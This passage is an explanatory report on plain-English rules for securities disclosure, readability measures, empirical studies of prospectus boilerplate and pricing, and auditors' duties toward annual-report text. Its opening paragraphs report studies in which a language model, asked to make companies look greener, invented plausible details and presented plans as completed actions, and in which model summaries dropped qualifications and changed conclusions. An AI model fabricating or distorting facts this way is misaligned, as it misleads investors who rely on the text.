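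They then told the same model to make the responses of 100 companies outside the A List look greener. With no limits on its changes, it invented plausible detail and turned plans into completed actions. When told not to change the facts, it wrote more clearly and at greater length, and added aspirations that nobody could verify. The paired comparisons were less affected by this rewriting than the ratings were. But a model that sees only the text cannot check whether a company has finished a project.

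Simplifying a filing can also change the conclusion drawn from it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, took the MD&A sections of 300 quarterly reports from large US companies and had a model cut each to about 4 percent of its length. Two other models read the full and shortened versions and rated the company's outlook as good, neutral or bad. The summary changed the rating in 31.5 percent of cases, compared with 7.0 percent when the models reread the full text.

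The summaries kept the headline results but dropped many of the qualifications. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25 percent of the facts in the originals but only 9 percent in the summaries. Restoring the missing context brought back the original decision in 37 percent of the changed cases, compared with 16 to 19 percent for adding boilerplate or random facts. Telling the model to keep qualifications reduced the share of changed decisions to 21.2 percent, and the best method tried reduced it to 19.5 percent. Lee and colleagues used models as readers, and the decision based on the full text was not necessarily right, but the shorter, easier text clearly did not convey the same message.

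Evidence from studies of people is more encouraging but uneven. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes a 2024 paper by Kim and co-authors in which participants forecast companies' earnings. Compared with reading raw transcripts of earnings calls, reading summaries matched to their level of knowledge made sophisticated participants' forecasts 18 percent more accurate and other participants' forecasts 7 percent more accurate. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), by three of the same researchers, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, also studied whether ChatGPT could help investors process filings, but Nikolaev withdrew the preprint in October 2025.

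### A clear text that hides the main fact

The pump manufacturer from the previous section can show what all these scores miss. Suppose its largest customer has just given notice that it will stop buying. The company writes:

> We had a good year. Sales rose to $150 million, and we sold more pumps than ever. Most of our large customers have been with us for years. They are free to leave on 60 days' notice. If one did, our sales could fall. We work hard to keep them all.

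A candid version would be:

> Our largest customer, which bought $48 million of the $150 million of pumps we sold last year, has given us notice that it will stop buying in June. Our yearly sales will then fall to about $102 million, below the $120 million our loan agreement requires. Our bank will then be able to demand immediate repayment of the $40 million we owe. We have only $6 million in cash.

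| | Evasive version | Candid version |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 51 | 72 |
| Average words per sentence | 8.5 | 24 |
| Words of three or more syllables | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Fog Index | 4.2 | 11.8 |
| Sentence Bog | 2.1 | 16.5 |

The evasive version scores better on every measure, and its file would be smaller. An editor could improve the candid version by splitting its long second sentence, but editing the evasive version for readability would not tell readers that the customer is leaving. A language model might flag the evasive text as vague, but it could not supply the missing fact. An investor could argue that "If one did" is a half-truth because it presents as a possibility something that has already happened, but the investor would first have to learn about the notice from another source.

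### Asking readers

The most direct way to test a text is to give it to the people it is for. Center for Plain Language's *Research review finds most readability formulas outdated and overrated* reports on a review by Karen Schriver, which found that user testing was the best benchmark for plain language. A tester gives the document to people like the intended readers and asks them questions that it ought to answer. The tester can also time them as they look for one fact, such as the amount the company owes its bank. The results are the share of correct answers and the share of readers who found the fact in time.

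The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, used this method before it replaced the standard mortgage disclosure forms in 2013. Its contractor tested the old and new forms on 858 consumers in 20 places by asking them questions about sample loans. The Bureau reported that people using the new forms did 29 percent better. It could spread the cost of the test over millions of mortgages because every lender uses the same forms. Each prospectus is different, so a company would have to pay for its own test.

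The results depend heavily on who writes the questions. If the pump manufacturer chose them, it could ask how much its sales were, and readers of the evasive version would all answer correctly. A regulator could fix the questions in advance and ask, "Has any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of sales said that it will leave?" Readers of the evasive version could not answer this, so the test would expose the omission. But the test would work only for facts the regulator thought to ask about, and a company that lied would still pass.

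### What could serve as a legal test

A readability formula can be written into law. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45 on the Flesch scale, which combines sentence length with syllables per word. The test is easy to apply, and a company can check its score before filing. It may work tolerably well for insurance policies, where state regulators also control what the contract says. Companies have more freedom in what they tell investors, and a minimum score would favor the evasive version above.

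The Fog and Bog indexes are better suited to screening. SEC staff could use either to decide which drafts to read first, as long as a bad score led only to a human review. The Bog Index is the better choice because it does not penalize long words that readers know. File size is useful for research on thousands of filings, but it is a poor guide to how readable any one filing is. A language model could flag undefined terms or vague claims for a reviewer. Its score would be a poor legal standard because it may change with the model and the prompt, and companies could use the same model to revise their drafts until they passed.

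Reader testing is the only one of these methods that could support a legal requirement that readers understand a document. The rule would have to specify the questions, the type of reader and the pass mark. Because of the cost, testing would make most sense for the front part of a first prospectus, which investors often have little else to compare with. The SEC could start without a pass mark, because under Rule 461 it already considers whether a company has made a "bona fide effort" to write readably. A record of testing the draft on ordinary investors and fixing what they misunderstood would be good evidence of that effort.

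## What happened to filings after 1998

Companies wrote plainer prospectuses when the SEC's rule took effect, but the improvement peaked after about two years and then partly reversed. Meanwhile, the documents grew far longer. Colesanti's *Demanding Substance or Form?* (2012) describes the results of the first textual studies of the SEC's handbook as mixed. Later researchers used larger samples and software to count the faults listed in the rule.

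### A jump in 1998 and a slide after 2000

Loughran and McDonald (2014, *Regulation and financial disclosure*) examined prospectuses and 10-Ks from 1994 to 2009 and concluded that the rule had a substantive effect on how managers wrote. The 10-K results are more interesting because the rule did not at first cover 10-Ks. After 1998, companies were more likely to improve the style of their 10-K before selling new shares, and better governed companies were more likely to comply. *Measuring Readability in Financial Text* (Tinbergen Institute, 2010), the abstract of a Loughran seminar on related work, links more readable 10-Ks to more trading by small investors.

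Some of this improvement may not have been fully voluntary. Companies that reused their 10-K's risk factors in a prospectus had to write them in plain English, so those planning a share sale had a legal reason to make the annual report clearer first. In 2005 the SEC required plain English in the risk factors of all 10-Ks, so only earlier filings show what companies did without being required to.

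McClane (2018), in *Regulating Substance Through Form*, looked more closely at prospectuses from companies that first sold shares to the public between 1996 and 2010. He collected 2,255 of them and mostly analyzed the first draft each company filed. An algorithm counted how often each draft followed or broke the SEC's style advice, for example on sentence length, passive verbs, legal jargon, personal pronouns and superfluous words.

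Because long sentences are much more common than double negatives, McClane put each count on a common scale before combining them. The average prospectus gets zero, and one point equals one standard deviation, a measure of how widely prospectuses differ. If the average prospectus has 200 passive verbs and the standard deviation is 50, a prospectus with 100 would earn two points for that item. The combined points are the plain English score, and a higher score means closer compliance. Loughran and McDonald's research on 10-Ks used the same approach.

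Scores were flat or rising gently until January 1998, when the SEC adopted the rule. They then climbed steeply, peaked in mid-2000 and drifted down. The MD&A's score ended well below its level before the rule, and only the section on how the company will use the money kept its gain.

McClane measured boilerplate separately, as similarity to the wording of other prospectuses from the same industry in the previous year. He used cosine similarity, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. Scores range from 0, when the texts share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. "Higher rates could reduce profits" and "Lower rates could reduce profits" share four of their five words, so they score 0.8 even though they mean opposite things. A high score can therefore reflect shared vocabulary rather than copying, but McClane got consistent results from a second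 method that takes word order into account. He also adjusted for harmless framing language, such as the words that introduce a profit figure.

On average, a prospectus was 37 percent similar to recent ones from its industry, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The table shows the differences between sections before and after McClane adjusted for the company's industry and age, the size of the sale and other factors.

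| Section | Average similarity to recent prospectuses | Change in similarity after October 1998 | Change in plain English score after October 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 36% | −6.0 points | +2.8 |
| MD&A | 33% | −1.1 points | +0.9 |
| Use of proceeds | 23% | −5.1 points | +1.2 |
| Business description | 15% | −3.2 points | +2.3 |
| Whole document | 37% | −6.5 points | +1.9 |

The changes are differences between all the prospectuses from before October 1998 and all the later ones up to 2010, so they average the better years with the years in which companies slipped back. Boilerplate fell until 2003 and then rose again in every section except the business description.

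McClane could not establish why compliance faded. Companies probably weren't ignoring the rule to save money, since those with better scores paid slightly lower legal fees, if anything, and took no longer to complete their sales. He thinks it more likely that lawyers and the SEC turned their attention elsewhere. The SEC's later publications fit that explanation. IR Impact's *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?* (2016) points out that the SEC's 341-page consultation on its disclosure rules that year devoted two sentences, 51 words in all, to plain English.

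The SEC's main way to enforce its plain-language rules is to delay a badly written prospectus. If its staff had done this often, companies with low scores should have waited longer between filing their first draft and selling their shares, but McClane found no such pattern. Although some of these companies may have fixed their drafts quickly once SEC staff commented, the result suggests that poor style rarely delayed a company much.

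### How much the rule itself caused

A simple comparison of filings from the late 1990s and the mid-2000s would mix the effects of the plain English rule with those of other events. Internet share prices soared and then collapsed in 2000, which changed the kinds of company that went public. That year the SEC also adopted Regulation FD, which bars companies from giving important information to favored investors before everyone else. Enron failed in late 2001, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. *Determinants and Consequences of Earnings Disclosure Readability*, a dissertation on earnings announcements from 1997 to 2007, finds that the plain English guidelines, Regulation FD and Sarbanes-Oxley affected readability differently.

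McClane also had no exempt prospectuses to compare with the rest, because every company going public came under the rule on the same day. Loughran and McDonald's 10-Ks are an imperfect comparison group, because the SEC encouraged companies to use plain English in those as well. Researchers can look for a sharp break at the date the rule took effect and control for measurable factors, such as a company's industry and age, but they cannot rule out an unmeasured change that happened at the same time.

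The evidence for the break itself is fairly convincing. In several sections, boilerplate had been increasing before the rule and then began to fall, and plain English scores began to climb steeply as soon as the SEC adopted it. Boilerplate in risk factors began to fall in 1997, the year the SEC proposed the rule and criticized generic warnings. Regulation FD, the market crash and Enron all came too late to explain changes in 1997 and 1998. Plain English scores also improved most in the risk factors, which the new rule covered directly.

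The business description improved almost as much, although Rule 421(d) does not cover it. McClane treats this as a spillover, in which lawyers who had learned to write one section plainly did the same in others. But the SEC also strengthened Rule 421(b) in 1998, which covers the whole prospectus, so the improvement may have come from complying with that looser standard.

The rule probably caused the improvement between 1998 and 2000. The later decline is harder to explain. After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies had to cover more technical subjects, so a lawyer could have made the same effort as in 1999 and still produced a filing with a lower score. The improvement also does not prove that investors understood more, because the score counts the features that the SEC told companies to change.

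### The section that got worse when the SEC singled it out

In 2003 the SEC issued several statements telling companies to stop using generic language in the MD&A. The statements were not binding, but lawyers usually follow such guidance to avoid SEC comments that might delay a sale.

McClane tested the effect using difference-in-differences, comparing the change in the MD&A with the change in the other sections of the prospectus over the same period. For example, if boilerplate had risen by 7 percentage points in the MD&A and by 5 elsewhere, he would have attributed the extra 2 points to the guidance. The method assumes that the MD&A would have followed the other sections without the guidance.

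After the guidance, boilerplate in the MD&A rose more than in the other sections. The extra increase was about 2 percentage points when McClane tracked successive deals by the same underwriters' lawyers, and about 4 for deals by the same investment banks. He found no effect when he tracked the companies' own lawyers.

McClane suggests that the SEC's warning made underwriters and their lawyers more cautious. If SEC staff were going to study the MD&A closely, wording that had already passed their review would seem safer than new text. He also considers that companies may have had strategic reasons to stay vague under closer scrutiny. A third possibility, that everyone ignored the guidance, would not explain why the MD&A did worse than the other sections.

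The main threat to this result is Sarbanes-Oxley, which affected the MD&A more than sections such as the account of how a company will spend the money it raises. McClane replies that the new regulations did not address boilerplate. The regulations could still have increased it, because lawyers with a new technical subject to cover are likely to borrow each other's wording. The result is fairly good evidence that the guidance failed to reduce boilerplate, but weaker evidence that the guidance increased it.

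### Longer documents

The SEC expected the rule to shorten prospectuses, because the documents in its pilot program had been 11 percent shorter on average. In McClane's data, however, the average prospectus for a first share sale grew from just under 40,000 words in 1996 to just under 43,000 in 2000 and over 115,000 in 2015. Length did not fall even in the years when style was best. At 250 words a minute, reading the average prospectus would have taken just under three hours in 2000 and more than seven and a half in 2015.

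Filings were already growing before the plain-English rules. *Promise & Peril of Plain English* (Tucker and Xia, 2023) cites earlier research on a sample of Fortune 500 companies, whose 10-Ks grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 166 in 2004, and whose MD&A sections grew from about 2 pages in 1974 to 24 in 2004.

In a 2017 study, the accounting researchers Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found that 10-Ks became longer, harder to read, more repetitive, less specific and fuller of boilerplate between 1996 and 2013. The researchers used software that sorts text into topics according to which words tend to occur together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all of the growth in length: fair value (the estimated market price of assets), internal controls and risk factors. New requirements from the SEC and from the body that sets US accounting standards explained most of the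 increase.

This helps to explain how companies could follow the style rule and still produce documents that were harder to use. The SEC regulated how companies wrote risk factors, but it also required annual reports to cover more subjects, including risk factors from 2005. A company could keep its sentences short and still add thousands of them to its report.

Mutual funds provide a test of recommending a length instead of requiring one. Since 2009 a fund has been able to send investors a short summary prospectus and put the full version online. The SEC recommends three to four pages for the summary. Tucker and Xia downloaded 213,861 of these filings from 2010 to 2020. They removed updates that lacked a section on risks, kept only each fund's latest version for each year, and estimated length from word counts.

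| | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the summary prospectus, in pages | 4.7 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Share taken up by the section on principal risks | 35% | 43% | 48% |

The average summary was already too long in 2010, and it grew in each of the next ten years. The risk section more than doubled, from 1.6 to about 3.8 pages. The SEC's staff had complained to the funds' trade association in 2010 that funds gave lists such as "correlation, counterparty, credit, leverage, liquidity, market and valuation risks" without explaining how any of these would affect the fund. Tucker and Xia attribute such lists to the fear of leaving something out.

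Tucker and Xia also found that the summaries were written at a college reading level or above. Funds with good past returns wrote more readable summaries, and riskier funds wrote less readable ones. That resembles Li's finding for company reports, but riskier funds often hold more complicated investments, so difficult prose may reflect the subject as well as a wish to hide it. One fund they quote tried to explain derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset, and warned that they "may be difficult to terminate or otherwise offset." Tucker and Xia argue that the simple wording in such passages hides important details, but that a complete explanation would confuse ordinary investors.

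They recommend that the SEC use software to monitor length and readability, and that it tell funds they will not be liable for leaving a risk out of the summary if they disclose it elsewhere. The second recommendation resembles the safe harbor that the SEC refused in 1998. In 2020 the SEC instead proposed that funds list their risks in order of importance and that a risk count as "principal" if it threatened more than 10 percent of the fund's assets. It adopted other parts of that package in 2022 but not these.

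### Share prices, lawsuits and legal fees

Few ordinary investors read a whole prospectus, but McClane still expected its style to affect prices, for three reasons. Most of the first buyers in a share offering are large institutions, whose staff read at least part of it. Investors at a company's presentations may need to find facts in it quickly. And lawyers have to ask the company questions to replace a generic warning with a specific one, which can produce information that nobody had collected, such as the pump manufacturer's $120 million sales threshold.

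McClane used underpricing as his main indicator. If a company sells its shares to the first investors at $20 and they close at $25 on their first day of trading, the first-day return is 25 percent, and the company has received $5 less per share than investors were willing to pay that day. Banks aim for a discount of about 15 percent, but the first-day rise is often larger. One theory is that investors who know little about a company demand a bigger discount to compensate for the risk.

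Prospectuses with more boilerplate did go with larger first-day returns. An increase of 10 percentage points in similarity went with a first-day return higher by:

- 2.3 to 2.7 percentage points for risk factors
- 4.4 to 4.6 points for the MD&A
- 4.9 to 6.3 points for the use of proceeds

The result for the business description was not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. The result for the prospectus as a whole stopped being significant when McClane accounted for which bank managed the sale.

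The plain English score had no significant link with first-day returns in any section. In his introduction, McClane describes the relationship as negative, as the theory predicts, but most of the coefficients in his results are slightly positive and so close to zero that the sign means little. These results give little support to the six writing principles, and the evidence that style matters to share prices comes almost entirely from the measure of copying.

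The other indicators showed a similar pattern. A company and its bank usually announce a price range before they meet investors, and a final price above that range suggests that they misjudged demand. A price above the range was more likely when the risk factors, the MD&A or the use of proceeds contained more boilerplate. The plain English score made no significant difference.

Filings with 10 more points of boilerplate in the risk factors were also about 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to be followed by a class action within a year; the average chance was 4 percent. But more boilerplate in the business description was associated with fewer lawsuits, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that generic wording attracts them. Plain English again had no significant effect, so McClane's data support neither the lawyers' fear that simpler text would increase liability nor the SEC's expectation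 that it would reduce it.

Copying does save money on lawyers. McClane estimates that 10 more points of similarity across a prospectus were associated with legal fees about $52,000 lower. If the extra boilerplate is in the risk factors, he puts the loss from underpricing at $5.1 million to $6.1 million. That looks too high, because the average company in his data raised $93.2 million, and his own underpricing estimates of 2.3 to 2.7 percent imply a loss of roughly $2.1 million to $2.5 million. This smaller loss is still about 40 times the saving in legal fees.

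A company should not expect to gain $2 million by rewriting its risk factors, because weaker companies may both copy more and sell their shares at a larger discount. McClane controlled for the company's age, the money raised and whether it had venture capital investors, and he found similar results when he looked only at deals by the busiest banks, but he accepts that none of this proves cause and effect. In his unadjusted data, longer prospectuses were also associated with less underpricing, so investors seem to gain something from the extra pages.

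McClane found that companies with better scores paid no more in legal fees, which also fits the SEC's 1998 forecast that the extra drafting cost would be temporary. But his measure of speed starts when a company files its first draft, so it misses any extra weeks the writers spent before that.

### Borrowing costs

The best attempt to isolate the rule's effect is a study of 3,659 corporate bonds issued between 1994 and 2014. *Does Readability of Financial Disclosures Affect the Bond Market?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the accounting professors Samuel Bonsall and Brian Miller, summarizes their findings. Companies with less readable annual reports received worse credit ratings and paid more to borrow. The two main rating agencies, Standard & Poor's and Moody's, also disagreed more often, and by wider margins, about these companies' bonds.

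Suppose a company's report is harder to read than three-quarters of the others, and the company improves it to the middle of the range. Bonsall and Miller estimate that the company would save about $440,000 a year in interest, or one tenth of a percentage point, on a $430 million bond, the average size in their sample. The estimate is based on correlations, and a company with a complicated or troubled business might have both a difficult report and expensive debt.

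To get closer to cause and effect, they used the 1998 rule as a natural experiment, in which an outside event affects some companies but not similar ones. Companies that already had an active shelf registration could keep selling bonds under their old document until it expired, while companies without one had to write a new prospectus in plain English. The companies with a shelf served as a comparison group, which McClane did not have.

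After the rule, prospectuses from companies without a shelf registration were nearly 9 percent more readable than was typical before it. The companies' credit ratings improved, rating agencies disagreed less often, and the yields on their new bonds narrowed by nearly 24 percent.

The direction of the last result is more credible than its size, because a modest improvement in wording seems unlikely to cut borrowing costs by almost a quarter. Companies with a shelf registration tend to be larger and to borrow more often, and they may respond differently to market conditions. The rule took effect in October 1998, weeks after Russia defaulted on its debt and unsettled bond markets around the world. If that turmoil affected the two groups differently, it accounts for part of the gap.

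The SEC wrote the rule for ordinary investors, but rating agencies and bond buyers are professionals. If clearer prose lowers borrowing costs, companies have a financial reason to write clearly even when nobody enforces the rule, which makes the decline after 2000 more puzzling. Perhaps managers do not notice a saving of a tenth of a percentage point, or the people who draft the prospectus do not share in it.

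### Whether investors chose better

The SEC wanted to help investors make better decisions, but the evidence on that is less encouraging. The economists John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian tested the mutual fund summary prospectus in an experiment published in 2011. Participants each chose a portfolio of share funds and a portfolio of bond funds, with some given the full prospectuses and others the summaries. The researchers found no evidence that the summaries changed what people chose.

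Some of the funds in the experiment charged a sales load, a fee that investors pay when they buy or sell. This fee matters most for short investments, because returns have little time to make up for it. Yet participants did not avoid loads even when the investment would last only a month. They either misunderstood or overlooked the fees, or expected their chosen fund to beat the cheapest one by at least 24 percentage points a year. A shorter document evidently does not help much if readers do not know which of its numbers to act on.

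This study tested length and layout in a single product, and participants chose among a limited set of funds, so it does not show that clear language never improves a decision. IR Impact's *Easy-to-read financial results lower reliance on outside sources, finds study* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants valued a company from its earnings release and could also read comments from outside analysts. When the release was hard to read, participants felt less comfortable judging the company, and the analysts' positive or negative comments influenced them more. Participants who did not look at outside sources valued the company lower when its release was harder to read.

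So readers do react to poor writing, but that experiment measured how much they relied on the company's text and how highly they valued the company, not whether they judged it correctly. Relying more on a candid release is an improvement, but when a release is clear and misleading, readers might be better off relying on the analysts.

Investors also have to open the document. Using the SEC's server records, Tucker and Xia found that an average of 138 individuals viewed each fund's summary prospectus on the SEC's site in 2017. Total readership is larger, because investors also get the documents from fund companies, brokers and retirement plans. Analysts, such as those at the fund-rating company Morningstar, also read them and pass on what they learn.

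McClane expected software to make style less important. Software can process long documents easily, and standard wording makes it easier to spot the sentence in which one company departs from the rest. In 2018 he noted that few ordinary investors had such tools. Chatbots have since made them widely available, but the summaries that Lee and colleagues tested in 2026 dropped many of the qualifications.

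The SEC last tried to address length in 2020, when it required companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to include a summary. Atkins complains that many companies simply added the summary to their long lists. That is plausible, because a company with 40 pages can comply by writing two more, while cutting 25 to avoid the requirement would expose it to lawsuits over anything it removed.

Researchers could test the claim by looking at companies close to the 15-page limit. If the requirement encourages brevity, unusually many risk factor sections should now end just under the limit, and companies that slightly exceeded it before 2020 should have shortened theirs more than companies already below it. To find out whether the summary helps investors, researchers would have to give some people the full section and others the summary, then ask both groups which risks could damage the company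 most.

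## What the financial auditor must do with the rest of the annual report

An auditor might notice that a readable annual report is misleading. Auditors spend weeks in the company's records but do not have to test the prose around the accounts, so what they catch in it depends mostly on what they learned while checking the numbers.

### The US duty to read and consider

AS 2710 applies to annual reports that companies send to shareholders or file with the SEC, annual reports that charities distribute to the public, and any other document a client asks the auditor to look at. J. Robert Brown Jr., then a PCAOB board member, recalled in 2020 that the accounting profession issued the original standard in December 1975, after the SEC's chief accountant asked it to consider the question. The PCAOB adopted the profession's standards on an "interim" basis in 2003, soon after Congress created the board.

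The auditor also checks whether the way information is presented is consistent with the financial statements, so an auditor could object to a chart that makes flat profits look steep even if every figure in it is right. An auditor who finds an inconsistency has to work out whether the accounts or the prose is wrong. If it is the prose, the auditor asks the company to change it.

If the company refuses, the auditor tells the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, and considers stronger steps depending on the circumstances. The PCAOB lists adding a paragraph about the inconsistency to the auditor's report, refusing to let the company use the report in the document, and resigning. Withholding the report is a serious threat because a company cannot properly file a 10-K without it.

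The auditor has a weaker duty for what AS 2710 calls material misstatements of fact, which are false statements that do not conflict with the accounts. The auditor does not have to look for them but should discuss any they notice with the company, bearing in mind that they may lack the expertise to judge the statement, that there may be no standard for judging it, and that opinions may legitimately differ. An auditor who is still concerned suggests that the company consult someone else, such as its lawyer. If the false statement remains, the auditor writes to the company and its audit committee and considers taking legal advice. AS 2710 does not expressly list telling investors as a step.

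In a normal year the auditor's report does not mention any of this, so an investor who reads a 10-K cannot tell from that report whether the auditor has read the MD&A or what the auditor thought of it.

The auditor's duty does not cover websites. PCAOB's *AI 20* ("AI" stands for auditing interpretation) treats a website as a means of distributing information, not as a "document". A company can therefore post its audited accounts beside press releases and product claims that the auditor has no duty to read. According to Brown, auditors also have no duty to perform procedures on earnings releases, investor presentations or calls with analysts, where investors often first hear the results.

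### The international standard and its UK version

Many countries outside the United States use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) or base their own on them. The IAASB's standard on other information is ISA 720 (Revised). The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), keeps the international text and adds its own requirements. The FRC's latest version, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 720 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

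Under the international text, the auditor compares selected figures in the other information with the financial statements and considers whether the prose fits everything else the auditor learned during the audit. AS 2710 does not require the second comparison, which matters a great deal for statements about the future. Suppose a company paid a premium to buy a rival. To decide whether the accounts still value that business fairly, the auditor will have studied management's forecasts for it. If those forecasts are cautious and the chief executive's letter predicts rapid growth, the auditor has a reason to object, even though no figure in the accounts contradicts the letter.

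For everything else, the auditor must "remain alert" to signs of error. The FRC gives as two examples a statement that conflicts with the reader's general knowledge and a contradiction between two parts of the annual report. It mentions greenhouse gas emissions as a subject the auditor may not have learned about in the audit.

The auditor does not have to compare every figure. Less experienced staff can do the comparing, and a senior auditor who knows the company well can often rely on memory. The UK additions require the auditor to understand, to the extent necessary, how the company prepares the other information and which laws and rules apply to it, and then to consider whether the text appears to break them.

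The definition of a misstatement is much broader than the work the auditor must do. Other information is misstated if it is wrong or otherwise misleading, for example because it "omits or obscures" something readers need to properly understand a matter it discloses. An auditor therefore has grounds to object to buried facts. In the FRC's example of an omission, an annual report claims to present the performance indicators management uses but leaves one out.

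The words "a matter disclosed" limit this, much as US law distinguishes half-truths from silence. Under the international text, a company that discusses a subject must not do so misleadingly, but leaving the subject out entirely is not a misstatement. The UK version goes further and also treats omitting something the law requires in the annual report as a misstatement.

The FRC ties materiality to the economic decisions of the people who use the financial statements. A false claim that matters to a company's workers or neighbors but would not affect an investor's decisions may therefore not count as material.

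If management refuses to correct a material misstatement, the auditor takes the matter to the board. If the board also refuses, the auditor must take appropriate action, such as describing the misstatement in the auditor's report or resigning. In the UK, the auditor can also speak at the shareholders' meeting. In rare cases, the refusal may cast so much doubt on management's honesty that the auditor declines to give an opinion on the accounts.

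Even so, the FRC states that this work is not an assurance engagement and that the auditor does not have to obtain assurance about the other information.

| | AS 2710 (US) | ISA 720 (Revised) (international) | ISA (UK) 720 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents covered | Annual reports to shareholders, annual reports filed with the SEC, charities' public annual reports, and others at the client's request | The annual report, which may consist of several documents | The same, plus documents that it incorporates by cross-reference or that the company sends to shareholders with it |
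| Work required | Read the text and consider whether it is consistent with the financial statements; respond to any false statement of fact noticed | Compare selected figures with the financial statements; consider consistency with what the auditor learned in the audit; stay alert for other errors | The same, plus consider whether the text appears to break the rules that apply to it |
| What the auditor's report says | Nothing, unless the auditor chooses to describe an inconsistency that the company will not correct | That the auditor gives no assurance on the text, and either that there is nothing to report or what the uncorrected misstatement is | The same, plus opinions that company law requires on some parts |

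UK company law requires auditors to state whether, in their opinion, the strategic report (the directors' account of the business, its performance and its risks) and the directors' report are consistent with the accounts and meet the legal requirements. Auditors must also say whether they have identified material misstatements in either report. They base these statements on the work done in the audit, so the law requires a firmer conclusion but no extra evidence.

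### Two claims in one letter

The pump manufacturer from the earlier examples shows what these duties amount to in practice. Its chief executive writes to shareholders in the annual report:

> Sales grew by 12 percent last year. Our new high-pressure pump passed all its safety tests.

The audited accounts show sales of $150 million, up 2 percent from $147 million. The auditor asks about the difference and learns that the chief executive added $15 million of undelivered orders, which would bring the total to $165 million and the growth to 12 percent. But the chief executive wrote "sales" in the letter, and in the accounts a pump counts as sold only on delivery.

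Under either standard, the auditor would ask the company to correct the letter, and the company would probably agree, because the error is easy to prove. If it refused, a US auditor could add a paragraph to the auditor's report or take one of the other steps. A UK auditor who stayed in the job would have to describe the misstatement, perhaps by writing that the letter reports growth of 12 percent but the financial statements show 2 percent.

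The safety claim is harder, because the accounts contain nothing about the tests. What happens depends on what the auditor has come across.

| What the auditor knows | Under AS 2710 | Under ISA (UK) 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the tests | No duty to check the claim | No duty to check the claim |
| Board minutes, which the auditor read for the audit, record that the pump failed a test | The auditor raises a misstatement of fact with the company and the audit committee; investors may never hear of it | The claim conflicts with knowledge from the audit; if the company will not correct it, the auditor's report must describe it |
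| Another page of the annual report mentions a redesign after a failed test | The same, if the auditor notices | The auditor should be alert to the contradiction and ask for an explanation |
| The minutes record that the company dropped its hardest test | The claim is literally true, so the auditor has weaker grounds to object | The letter omits something readers need in order to understand the claim, so the auditor can treat it as misstated |

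In the top row, the UK auditor states that it has "nothing to report" about the other information. This statement covers both the sales figure, which the auditor compared with the accounts, and the safety claim, which nobody outside the company examined, so shareholders cannot tell from it which of the two was checked.

Under the international wording, the auditor also states that it gives no assurance on the text. But "we have nothing to report" sounds much like the conclusion of a limited assurance engagement. The two differ in the evidence the auditor gathers beforehand, which readers of the report do not see.

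### Why the two controls rarely meet

Neither standard covers the prospectus, the document for which the SEC wrote its plain English rule. AS 2710, the international standard and the FRC's version all exclude securities offering documents. The international standard and the FRC's version also exclude preliminary announcements of results.

Other standards apply in a US share sale. One of them, AS 6101, covers the "comfort letters" that auditors write to the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and to certain other parties who request them. The letters are not addressed to the investors who buy the shares. In November 2026 the PCAOB proposed amending AS 6101, but the proposal concerns what an auditor can say about later changes in particular lines of the accounts, not about prose.

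The two controls therefore overlap mainly in the risk factors of the 10-K, which must be in plain English and which the auditor reads. Even there, the auditor considers only the content and leaves the style to the SEC. Generic warnings rarely conflict with the accounts, so an auditor following AS 2710 has little reason to object to them.

### "Fair, balanced and understandable"

The UK has tried to address clarity and accuracy together. Since 2012 the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the FRC maintains, has asked boards to state that they consider the annual report and accounts, taken as a whole, to be fair, balanced and understandable. It also asks them to state that the report gives shareholders the information they need to assess the company's position, performance, business model and strategy. Boards can either follow the Code's provisions or explain why they have not.

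The directors are responsible for this statement, but the UK Listing Rules require companies that report against the Code to have the auditor review it, along with some of the board's other statements, before publication. The rules do not require the auditor to publish the result. Under the FRC standard, however, if a reviewed statement is materially inconsistent with what the auditor knows and the company does not correct it, the auditor must describe that statement in the auditor's report.

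The FRC suggests that an auditor could do this by reading the minutes of the board and its committees, looking at the papers that directors relied on, asking directors how they reached their view, or attending the audit committee meeting that approves the annual report. If the annual report's account of the audit committee's work leaves out a matter that the auditor raised with the committee and thinks the company should have disclosed, the auditor must include that matter in the auditor's report.

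This check could catch an omission that every readability measure missed. The evasive version of the pump manufacturer's report left out the notice from its largest customer. An auditor would probably know about the notice, because losing that customer could threaten the company's survival. The auditor could then object that the report is neither fair nor balanced without it.

An auditor will find it harder to judge whether the report is "understandable", and the Code gives no score or test for this. Weeks spent with the company's finance staff help an auditor check whether the report is balanced, but they also make the auditor a poor substitute for an ordinary shareholder. A board that wanted evidence could show the draft to a few shareholders and ask them questions about it, but the Code does not require this.

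The statement can also turn into boilerplate. Almost every board that follows the Code makes it each year in nearly the same words, so readers cannot use it to tell a candid report from an evasive one. Any benefit comes from what directors do before they sign, because having to call the report "balanced" gives them a reason to ask why the worst news of the year is on page 90.

### The American attempt to make auditors report

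In 2011 the PCAOB asked the public how auditors could tell investors more, and it received 155 comment letters. PCAOB (2013) then proposed two standards. Under one, auditors would describe "critical audit matters", the parts of the audit that called for the most difficult judgments. The other was meant to strengthen AS 2710 and would have replaced its duty to read and consider.

That second proposal would have required the auditor to evaluate the annual report filed with the SEC against the evidence and conclusions from the audit, looking for misstatements of fact as well as inconsistencies with the accounts. The auditor's report would have described this responsibility and stated the result.

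The change was limited in practice. The law firm Davis Polk (2013) pointed out that auditors would not have had to perform procedures on text, mostly non-financial, that was not directly related to the financial statements and for which the audit did not require evidence. The pump manufacturer's auditor would have had to evaluate the claim about sales and publish a conclusion, but still would not have had to ask an engineer about the safety tests.

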